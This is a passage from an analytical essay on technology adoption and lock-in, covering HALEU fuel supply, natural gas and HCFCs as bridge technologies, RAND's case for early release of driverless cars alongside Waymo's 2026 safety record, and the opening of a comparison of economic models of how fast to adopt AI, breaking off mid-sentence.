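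This shortage is partly a coordination problem of the kind Arthur and David described. An enrichment company will not build capacity without customers, and a reactor developer cannot promise customers a plant unless it can get fuel. The developers have started to solve this by paying in advance. Oklo, X-energy, Radiant and Antares signed prepaid contracts with Centrus between August and November 2026, and Oklo's payment draws on money that Meta prepaid for electricity. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this private foresight, although the government is also supporting the Texas and Wyoming projects.

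Some of the light-water industry's equipment can help too. The same kind of centrifuge can make both fuels, and World Nuclear News' *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel* (2026) reports that in July the NRC allowed Framatome to make the coated-particle fuel at its existing plant in Richland, Washington. But light-water reactors can also compete for shared capacity. Centrus supplies ordinary reactor fuel under Russian and French contracts that end in 2027 and 2030. Its chief executive has told investors that it could use some of its planned HALEU capacity to make ordinary fuel if necessary, which would leave less for the reactors that need HALEU.

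## Natural gas and HCFCs, two substitutes meant to be temporary

The utilities that ordered light-water reactors expected to keep them. People adopt a bridge technology, by contrast, because it does less harm than the incumbent, and they expect something better to replace it later. Supporters of natural gas call it a bridge from coal to clean energy because a gas plant emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same electricity. In refrigeration, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do far more damage to the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on dates by which they would stop using HCFCs but set no such dates for gas.

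### How cheap gas can hold back clean energy

From about 2007, American drillers extracted large amounts of gas from shale by drilling horizontally and breaking the rock with high-pressure fluid. By 2018 shale output had grown more than twelvefold, and total US gas output had grown by half. Gas overtook coal as the main fuel for American electricity, and emissions from power stations fell from their 2007 peak. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, argue that cheap gas reduced emissions at first but did harm later, because it also changed what researchers worked on.

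Their model has three sources of electricity: coal, gas and clean energy. When gas becomes cheaper, power companies burn it in place of coal, which lowers the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. Gas also replaces some wind and solar power, and cheaper electricity leads people to use more. Emissions still fall at first if gas is clean enough compared with coal.

The slower effect works through directed technical change, the tendency of research to go where the profits are. Scientists in the model can improve either fossil-fuel power plants or clean energy. They compare the expected profits, which depend on the chance of success and on the revenue of the equipment they would improve. Cheap gas raises the revenue of fossil plants, because companies build and run more of them and spend less of their income on fuel. Some scientists stay in each field, since a crowded field offers each of them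 a lower chance of success. With the paper's value for this crowding, and leaving research subsidies aside, the split is

clean scientists / fossil scientists = (clean revenue / fossil plant revenue)²

Suppose the two revenues are equal, so that half of the scientists work on clean energy. If cheap gas then raises fossil plant revenue by 10 percent and lowers clean revenue by 10 percent (figures chosen for illustration), the ratio of clean to fossil scientists drops to (0.9/1.1)², or 0.67, and the clean share to 40 percent. Clean technology now improves by about 1.3 percent a year and fossil plants by 1.5 percent, instead of 1.4 percent for both. This small gap grows because better fossil plants earn more revenue, which attracts more scientists. Research therefore has increasing returns, as adoption does in Arthur's model.

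The boom's effect depends on how advanced clean energy already is when the boom starts. If clean energy is well advanced, the economy still gives up fossil fuels, but later. If it is far behind, the economy stays with fossil fuels even without the boom. Acemoglu and colleagues call the range between these two levels a fossil-fuel trap, where cheap gas keeps the economy on fossil fuels when it would otherwise have switched to clean energy.

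This result depends heavily on the assumption that a discovery about fossil plants improves both coal and gas plants, since they share parts such as boilers and superheaters, but does nothing for clean energy. In the terms of the first section, the share of experience that carries over to the successor is zero. That is reasonable for the equipment itself, because improving a boiler does not improve solar panels. But gas plants can help wind and solar by starting quickly when the wind drops or the sun sets. When Acemoglu and colleagues modeled gas and renewables as complements, the boom reduced emissions more at first, but it still reduced clean research for reasonable parameter values.

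### The estimates for US electricity

To fit the model to the United States, Acemoglu and colleagues used records of individual power plants from 2006 to 2010. Electricity cost about $38 per megawatt-hour from coal, $73 from clean sources and $78 from gas, of which $61.50 was fuel. They represented the boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction, because the cost of gas fuel fell from 2.8 times that of coal to 1.4 times. Halving the fuel cost brings gas power down to about $47, well below clean power.

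In the short run, the boom cuts carbon per unit of electricity by 11.5 percent and raises electricity use by 8 percent, so emissions fall by 4.5 percent. The long-run effect depends on policy. One set of estimates keeps US policies as they were up to 2020, and another adds the subsidies of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act and assumes they last forever.

| | Policies up to 2020 | With a permanent Inflation Reduction Act |
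|---|---|---|
| Outcome after the boom | Fossil-fuel trap | Clean transition, with a long delay |
| Effect of the boom on welfare, standard climate damages | −1.5% | −0.4% |
| Effect of the boom on welfare, high climate damages | −2.7% | −1.0% |
| Gain from the best policy if there had been no boom | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Gain from the best policy after the boom | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The welfare figures are equivalent to a permanent change in yearly consumption. The last two rows use standard damages. Under either set of policies, the boom makes emissions higher than they would otherwise have been from about 2023 onward, and 30 to 35 percent higher in 2100.

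The model probably overstates how much extra electricity people bought. Actual emissions from US power stations fell by 11.4 percent between 2006–10 and 2011–15, more than twice the modelled fall, and according to the paper, higher consumption probably did not matter much in practice. Gas may therefore have reduced emissions more in its first years than it did in the model.

The welfare loss also depends on whose losses count and how heavily future welfare is discounted. If Americans ignored climate damage in other countries, the boom would leave them 0.1 percent better off under the older policies and standard damages. Most of the harm falls on people who neither buy the electricity nor vote on the rules for producing it. Voluntary exchange is least reliable in this situation, as discussed in the first section. The calculation discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year solely because it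 is in the future, and the loss under the older policies would turn into a gain at rates above 2 percent.

Gas can still be a good bridge under the right policies, which in the model are a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research. The tax makes power companies pay for the damage from their emissions, and the boom hardly changes the best tax rate. The subsidy compensates for how little inventors earn from later discoveries that build on theirs. The best subsidy rate is about 70 percent without the boom and 25 percentage points higher in the boom's early decades, while the paper puts the actual rate at about 10 percent. With both policies, cheap gas always raises welfare, because society gets the cheaper fuel and keeps enough scientists working on its successor.

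### Did shale gas cause the fall in green patents?

American inventors filed 2,955 US patent applications for green energy in 2009, 1,755 in 2013 and 860 in 2016. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents falls from 1.52 before the boom to 1.08 after it. This is close to the actual fall from 1.47 to 1.02, even though they did not use the actual ratios to set the model's parameters.

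But the ratio also fell sharply in France and Germany, which produce no shale gas. The paper attributes this to European inventors selling to the American market and to Russian pipelines bringing more gas to Europe. It rejects Chinese solar production as the main cause, because American patents for wind power fell in the same way, but accepts that inventors may have used up the easier ideas.

The paper's regression suggests that gas was only part of the cause. Across 29 countries, a 1 percent fall in gas prices was associated with a fall of about 0.25 percent in the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents. At that rate, halving the price would lower the ratio by about 16 percent, roughly half of the 31 percent drop in the United States. The regression may understate the effect because it removes any response shared by inventors worldwide.

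Lazkano, Feng and Ayasli, in *Does the Shale Gas Revolution Hinder Clean Energy Innovation?*, tested the link with patents from 134 countries. They compared the United States, Canada and Mexico with the rest before and after 2005, when Congress exempted hydraulic fracturing from a drinking-water law. Green technologies' share of electricity patents fell by about 12 percentage points relative to the other countries, and the fossil-fuel share rose by about 15. But they found no significant effect on renewables' share of the total or on the number of patents of any kind. With only three countries on one side of the comparison, anything else that set North America apart after 2005 could have produced the same shift. The researchers also treated European inventors as unaffected by shale gas. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right that shale gas influenced those inventors too, the comparison understates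 the effect.

*Did shale gas green the U.S. economy?* (Lindequist and Selent, 2025) estimates what would have happened without the shale gas boom by the synthetic control method, which compares the country with a weighted mix of others. It found that shale gas lowered yearly greenhouse gas emissions per person by about 7.5 percent and sped up the move to renewable energy between 2007 and 2019. This conflicts with the model, in which gas displaces some wind and solar power from the start. Flexible gas plants could explain the difference, since they make it easier to run a grid with a lot of wind and solar power. The study does not test for the long-run harm, because its period ends before emissions rise in the model.

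### Solar, wind and storage up to 2026

Clean power has grown quickly since then. Solar and wind reached a record 17 percent of US power generation, according to pv magazine (2026), and North American Clean Energy, a trade magazine, calculates that they produced 15.7 percent more electricity than coal in 2025. Electrek (2026) reports that all renewables together reached 25.7 percent of generation that year, while output from gas fell by 3.3 percent.

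Clean energy makes up an even larger share of the capacity planned for 2026. Energy Central's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers expected to add 86 gigawatts, including 43.4 of solar, 24 of batteries, 11.8 of wind and only 6.3 of gas. These figures somewhat overstate clean energy's contribution, because a solar farm runs for fewer hours than a gas plant can, and batteries store electricity without producing any. But batteries are taking over from gas the job of supplying power when solar and wind output falls. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, expects battery capacity on the main Texas grid to grow from about 15 gigawatts in 2025 to 37 by the end of 2027.

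This growth is consistent with the model, which forecast a trap only if policy stayed as it was in 2006–2020. The Inflation Reduction Act changed policy, and with the act in force the model predicts a late but rapid expansion. Nobody can observe how much earlier the expansion would have come without shale gas. In July 2025 Congress cut short many of the act's credits for wind and solar, so some of the building in 2026 may be a rush to qualify before they end.

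The growth does expose a gap in the argument for a trap. In the main model, clean technology improves only through American research, but American developers could buy solar panels that had become cheap through research and mass production abroad, much of it in China. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that research accounted for around 60 percent of the fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012, leaving the rest to other causes such as the scale of production. A country whose own inventors have turned to fossil fuels can still escape the trap if other countries keep improving clean technology. There is fairly good evidence that cheap gas drew some research away from clean energy, but much weaker evidence that it could have stopped the transition.

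### Hybrid cars

Hybrid cars, which combine a petrol engine with a battery and an electric motor, can both help and hinder the spread of battery cars. *The hybrid dilemma* (Mirzadeh Phirouzabadi, 2022) simulated the US market from 1985 to 2070 with equations that biologists use for interacting species, based on data about patents, publications, costs and sales. Removing hybrids cut sales of battery cars in 2030 from over 2 million to around 500,000, and in 2040 from over 6 million to 4.5 million. After the mid-2040s, however, battery cars sold better without hybrids, and by 2070 their sales were about 2 million higher. Hybrids helped battery cars mainly through shared technical knowledge and hindered them by competing for buyers. Total emissions were lowest when the simulation gave battery cars extra support and weakened petrol cars, and also weakened hybrids if they passed half of the market.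 The early benefit is more believable than the later harm, which depends on extending past relationships between the technologies by several decades.

### How HCFCs replaced CFCs

CFCs were the standard coolant in refrigerators and air conditioners for much of the twentieth century. They last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where their chlorine destroys ozone. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. According to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, they agreed in 1990 to end CFC use completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries were given more time to comply.

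HCFCs made these early dates easier to meet. Like CFCs, they contain chlorine, but their hydrogen makes most of them break down before they reach the ozone layer. The protocol lists each substance's ozone-depletion potential, which compares the damage done by a kilogram of it with that done by a kilogram of CFC-11. It also lists global warming potentials, which compare a kilogram's warming effect over 100 years with that of a kilogram of carbon dioxide. HCFC-22 became the usual coolant for home air conditioners, and manufacturers in rich countries later replaced it with R-410A, an equal mixture of two hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

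| Coolant | Ozone-depletion potential | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| R-410A | 0 | about 2,090 |

Kilogram for kilogram, HCFC-22 does about one-eighteenth as much damage to the ozone layer as CFC-12. Enough growth in use could cancel that improvement, so the Montreal Protocol regulated HCFCs as "transitional" substitutes. By the 1990s, rich countries had a schedule for cutting HCFCs to zero in several steps, while developing countries had only a freeze in 2016 and an end date of 2040.

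The developing countries' schedule was seriously flawed because it froze each country's HCFC use at its 2015 level, so a country that used more before then could go on using more for the next 25 years. Production rose quickly. IISD (2008), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, linked the rise to the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty through which projects in developing countries earned carbon credits. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and they could earn credits for destroying it. The more HCFC-22 a factory made, the more HFC-23 it had to destroy and the more credits it could sell.

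In September 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened the schedules for both groups in *Decision XIX/6*. EFCTC, a European fluorocarbon industry body, lists the old and new commitments side by side.

| Developing countries | Before 2007 | After 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2015 level | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cut by 2015 | None | 10% |
| Cut by 2020 | None | 35% |
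| Cut by 2025 | None | 67.5% |
| Cut by 2030 | None | 97.5% |
| Complete end | 2040 | 2040 |

The remaining 2.5 percent is an average for the years 2030 to 2040, and countries may use it only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. Rich countries had to cut their use by 75 percent by 2010, instead of the 65 percent required by the old schedule, and to stop in 2020 except for 0.5 percent for servicing over the next ten years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* estimated that the new schedule would cut developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58 percent compared with the old one.

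The HFCs that replaced HCFCs contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but many of them are strong greenhouse gases. Replacing HCFC-22 with R-410A ended the ozone damage but slightly increased the warming caused by each kilogram that leaked. The 2007 decision encouraged countries to choose substitutes with less effect on the climate and gave such projects priority for support from the treaty's fund, but it set no limit on HFCs. The HCFC schedule therefore forced manufacturers to give up HCFCs without controlling which substitute they adopted next.

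Governments addressed this in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. It requires rich countries to cut their use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 and most developing countries to cut theirs by 80 percent by 2045. A smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to make an 85 percent cut. The limits apply to total warming potential, so a country can use more of an HFC that causes less warming. Governments did not have to build a new institution for the amendment, which came nearly three decades after the original protocol, because the reporting rules, the fund and the practice of revising schedules already existed.

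### What the end dates did for refrigerants

Cheap gas reduces the expected profit from research on its successors, whereas a deadline for phasing out a technology increases it. Once a chemical company knows that HCFC sales must shrink, it has less to gain from improving HCFCs and can expect a market for a replacement. The main gas model would understate this benefit because its scientists consider only profits in the current five-year period, so a ban announced 20 years ahead would not affect their research until it was close. Companies that build chemical plants have to look further ahead. The final declaration of the 2023 UN climate conference recognised that "transitional fuels" can help the energy transition but set no date for their end, so investors in gas plants had no comparable warning.

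The history of HCFCs in developing countries shows that a distant end date does little by itself. These countries already had one before 2007, and production grew anyway. In 2007 negotiators kept that date but added an earlier baseline, a series of cuts and a promise of funding to cover the agreed extra costs. The small allowance for servicing also made switching cheaper, because owners did not have to scrap working machines.

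The refrigerant market was also easier to change. The protocol came to cover 96 chemicals in more than 240 sectors, but a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, so governments could control the supply without regulating every owner of a refrigerator. Several of them could also sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs and went on to sell HCFCs and HFCs. A gas company cannot move into solar panels as easily. Coolant was also a small part of the price of an air conditioner, whereas fuel was most of the cost of gas power.

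These advantages probably explain much of why countries gave up CFCs so quickly. They do not explain the difference between the HCFC schedules before and after 2007, because the producers and available substitutes were much the same in both periods. The dates and interim cuts therefore seem to have had their own effect, though new funding arrived at the same time and nobody can completely separate the two effects.

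Governments were not necessarily wrong to leave gas power without an end date when the shale boom began. In the years just before the boom, clean electricity cost almost twice as much as coal power, and batteries could not yet back up wind and solar on a large scale. A company that expected to close a new gas plant early might have kept its old coal plant running instead.

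## Driverless cars on public roads before they are nearly perfect

While people wait for a better technology, they keep using the old one, and on the roads researchers can measure the resulting harm. More than 37,000 people died in US traffic in 2016, and human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. Driverless cars do not get drunk or tired, but they make mistakes too, and developers discover many of those only by putting the cars in traffic. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many people would die if regulators kept driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect.

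Kalra and Groves's study for RAND, an American research organisation, is the clearest numerical case for releasing an imperfect technology early. When it appeared, developers had only small test fleets with a trained driver in each car. By June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That record makes it possible to check some of the study's assumptions.

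### Three thresholds and 500 futures

Kalra and Groves compared three rules for when companies may sell driverless cars. The permissive rule allows sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The strict rules require them to be 75 or 90 percent safer.

The model behind the comparison, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), calculates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars from assumptions the user supplies. These cover how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, whether people travel more because of them, and how traffic and ordinary cars would change anyway. The model does not forecast how the technology will develop. Kalra and Groves assumed that driverless cars learn from the variety of roads and weather they meet, so cars in wide use improve faster than cars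 in test fleets.

They ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time from first sales to 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

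Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reports that the permissive rule could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It saved more lives than the strict rules under nearly all conditions in the short run and under all conditions in the long run, when the difference was often more than half a million lives. The strict rules saved nearly as many lives only when the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

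They still did not recommend release at 10 percent. They suggested a middle ground, because a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

### Which assumption carries the result

A simplified version, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 400,000 deaths in each of the next five decades. Under early release, driverless cars reach 80 percent of miles after 40 years. Under the strict rule, sales start after 20 years with cars that are already 90 percent safer, and it takes another 30 years to reach 80 percent. The lives saved in each decade are

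400,000 × driverless share of miles × reduction in deaths per mile.

| Decade | Early: average share | Early: reduction in deaths | Early: lives saved | Strict: average share | Strict: lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 16,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 96,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 180,000 | 13.3% | 48,000 |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 252,000 | 40% | 144,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 288,000 | 66.7% | 240,000 |
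| Total | | | 832,000 | | 432,000 |

Early release saves about 1.9 times as many lives, the same ratio as in RAND's two scenarios. Now let T be the number of years developers need to make the cars 90 percent safer without selling them. For T up to 20, the strict rule saves

1,008,000 − 28,800T lives.

If test fleets improved as quickly as cars on sale, T would be about 15 and the strict rule would save 576,000. Faster learning therefore explains 144,000 of the 400,000 difference. The other 256,000 comes mostly from the slow spread of new cars. By year 15, cars released early cover 30 percent of miles, while under the strict rule driverless cars are only then going on sale. The strict rule catches up only if T is about six years or less, so the result depends mainly on how much developers can improve the cars without wide release.

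It also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers from the first day. If they are, each mile they take over saves lives, and early release can do harm at first only if people respond by driving over 11 percent more.

The example so far leaves out a backlash. Suppose a terrible crash in year 5 leads to a ban until year 20, and buyers are then so wary that the cars need 40 years to reach 80 percent of miles. Early release would save only about 324,000 lives, fewer than waiting. The people who lose most are those whom the later, safer cars would have protected. If p is the chance of such a backlash, and waiting carries no similar risk, early release saves more lives on average when

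832,000 − 508,000p > 432,000, or p < 0.79.

So a backlash would have to be both severe and very likely to reverse RAND's conclusion.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year RAND's early scenario begins. It ran its own taxis in a few places rather than selling cars to consumers, and it added cities one at a time.

Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The earlier rows in this table come from the company's updates at 170 million miles and, in Waymo (2026), at 220 million.

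| Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | −92% | −83% | −82% |
| 220 million | −94% | −82% | −82% |
| 271.3 million | −95% | −82% | −82% |

These cumulative figures show little recent improvement except in the most serious crashes, but older data show a larger improvement. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles and 79 by 271.3 million, so the rate fell from 0.48 per million miles over the first 71.1 million to 0.22 over the miles that followed. Waymo also added cities and updated its methods over that time, so experience may not explain the whole drop. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found a falling crash rate.

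The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's record over 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where they had driven little, their overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

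The comparison with human drivers favours Waymo in some ways. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. But Waymo's own comparison adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, and easier streets alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

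Deaths are rarer, so they take longer to measure. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) estimates that automated cars would have to drive 482 million kilometres (about 300 million miles) without a fatal crash to show with 99 percent confidence that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo has not driven that far, and says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. A rule requiring such proof before any release would be impossible to satisfy, because the proof has to come from driving.

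This record supports early release, but it also weakens RAND's assumption that rapid improvement depends on widespread use. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's total is less than 0.01 percent of that. Yet its cars passed the 75 percent threshold for injury crashes within six years of the Phoenix launch. A small fleet can evidently improve rapidly, at least on city streets in places with little snow, but Waymo's did have to carry passengers on public roads with no driver. The evidence is therefore stronger for a limited early release than for putting the cars on general sale once they are 10 percent safer.

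### Freeways in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Events over the following year supported his assessment.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety agency NHTSA, Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company paused freeway rides again and issued a recall. Driverless cars can be recalled through a software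 update, without a trip to a garage, and all 3,871 affected cars had the update within two weeks.

The problem continued after the update. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then reduced its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more entered closed lanes on November 9, bringing the total since October 1 to 11.

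California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". The DMV complained that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in every other market. The company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and the ban will last until it shows that its corrections work (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

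Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. It already had a fix for one, which covers its vehicles' failure to respond properly to police directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a fix for the other, which covers closed freeway lanes. The recalls affected all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

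School buses have been a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus with flashing lights and then drove on too soon. Waymo updated all the cars, but most of the violations happened after the update, and NHTSA is now investigating whether it failed.

The freeway closures do not contradict Waymo's good crash record, because nobody was hurt in them and the record covers only surface streets. Experience on city streets did not fully carry over to freeway construction zones. The pauses also show that a company can withdraw a faulty service almost at once. It can send out a correction just as quickly, but finding one that works has taken Waymo more than half a year.

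### What the Uber and Cruise crashes did to other companies

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although a safety driver was on board. Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing that December, but only on a small scale. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora.

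The crash did much less damage to the rest of the industry. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that by October California had given Waymo its first permit to test without a safety driver, and that 60 other companies could test with one. Waymo had to notify local governments, coordinate with the police and monitor its cars at all times. In 2019 Uber asked RAND how a company could establish that self-driving cars are acceptably safe, according to RAND's *Safe Enough*.

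Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, offers a closer comparison with Waymo. California DMV (2021) announced permits on the same day for both companies to charge for their services. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

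Waymo kept its permits and began limited operation in Austin in 2024, but regulators became more cautious towards the whole industry. California's 2026 rules apply to every company. They let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News adds that the rules set stricter safety criteria for permits and new standards for remote operators. The industry's trade association welcomed the rules as a workable path to deployment.

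In both cases the backlash eventually ended the responsible company's programme but left its main rival free to expand. Lindberg expected the opposite for nuclear power, where an accident in one type of reactor could end construction of all types. Regulators could treat car companies separately because each had its own permit and its own record. Two cases are too few to rule out a wider backlash, though, and the industry has not yet had an accident that killed many people at once. Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. Cruise's suspension suggests that such openness matters a great deal.

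### Lessons that stay inside one company

In RAND's model, driverless cars are a single technology that improves with every company's miles. In practice, each company learns mainly from its own. Waymo can use recordings of a failure to improve its next software version, so nearly all the relevant experience carries over. A competitor with a different design gets only what Waymo makes public. When Uber and Cruise closed their programmes, much of their experience was lost to everyone except the buyers of their assets and the companies that hired their staff.

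Recall filings are one way for developers to learn from each other's mistakes. Any developer can read that Waymo's software gave construction zones too little priority and test its own cars for the same fault. But the filing does not contain the code or driving data that would help fix it.

Crash reports are less useful than they could be because companies must report crashes, but not mileage, to the federal government. IIHS identified 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, also criticize the public data for lacking mileage. Without it, neither regulators nor competitors can tell whether one company's approach is safer than another's.

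This gives Waymo a lead that another company with a safer design would find hard to match. But passengers can switch from Waymo to Zoox without the kind of retraining that deterred typists from leaving QWERTY.

### Cars that customers already own

A company that sells cars has a harder time changing its design. In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was making had the hardware to drive itself fully, and substantially more safely than a human driver. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computer in older cars whose owners had bought the self-driving software.

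A carmaker can afford the switching cost of a new computer, but new sensors would cost more. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. If Tesla decided that it needed lidar too, it would have to refit a very large number of cars or tell their owners that the original promise was wrong. That gives it a reason to keep looking for a solution that works with cameras. This is evidence of a switching cost but not yet of lock-in, because Tesla's statements do not show that it would otherwise have chosen different sensors.

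Waymo owns its taxis, so it can retire old hardware without breaking a promise to a buyer. It already runs two generations of its system, and both appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, which concerns flooded roads.

RAND's model includes this problem through its assumption about upgrades. If nobody could update the cars in the simplified example, and the average car on the road were ten years behind the newest, early release would save 752,000 lives instead of 832,000, which is still far more than waiting would save. It would save even fewer if old hardware also held back the design of new cars.

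### Why road traffic suits early release

Few technologies are as easy to learn from in early use as driverless cars. A crash happens at a known time and place, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. IIHS could compare Waymo's driving with 222 billion miles of human driving, whereas chatbots have no comparable baseline. Regulators can also limit a service to the conditions in which it works, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on city streets.

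A tired driver makes a mistake in one car, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in thousands of cars at once, which is how seven of them could enter closed lanes on the same day. The danger from a shared fault grows with the fleet, so expanding gradually remains useful even after the average crash rate looks good.

Total harm can also fall while some groups are harmed more. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* gives the example of fewer deaths overall but more among cyclists, which the public might reject. Waymo's figures ease that worry, with 86 percent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 93 percent fewer involving pedestrians. But they do not count road workers separately, and road workers are the people most exposed when a car drives into a construction zone.

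## Two economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Waymo learned how its cars handled freeway construction zones by driving through them, and it could suspend the service almost at once. AI in general may not be so easy to test or withdraw, and two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite advice because they rest on different assumptions about this. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses AI, and that some users will be unable to stop using it. They recommend a very slow start. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes that society learns about harm only through use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption.

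Both models have a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's benefits and losses.

### When time alone reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals this, and from then on the technology causes damage at least equal to its output in each sector that uses it. Some of those sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it proved harmful to learning.

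The planner starts with a belief μ, the probability that the technology is harmful. For as long as no disaster happens, the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if the technology is harmful. Imagine 100 equally plausible technologies, of which 20 are harmful, and suppose that each year a disaster exposes one in twenty of the harmful ones. After a year, 19 of the remaining 99 are harmful, so a technology that has caused no disaster is now 19.2 percent likely to be harmful instead of 20.

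The equation has no term for how many people use the technology, so society becomes equally confident whether everybody uses it or nobody does. A disaster can also happen before anyone has adopted the technology, in which case it does no damage and serves only as a warning. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many possible misuses before a full rollout.

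The planner lets a sector switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, this condition is

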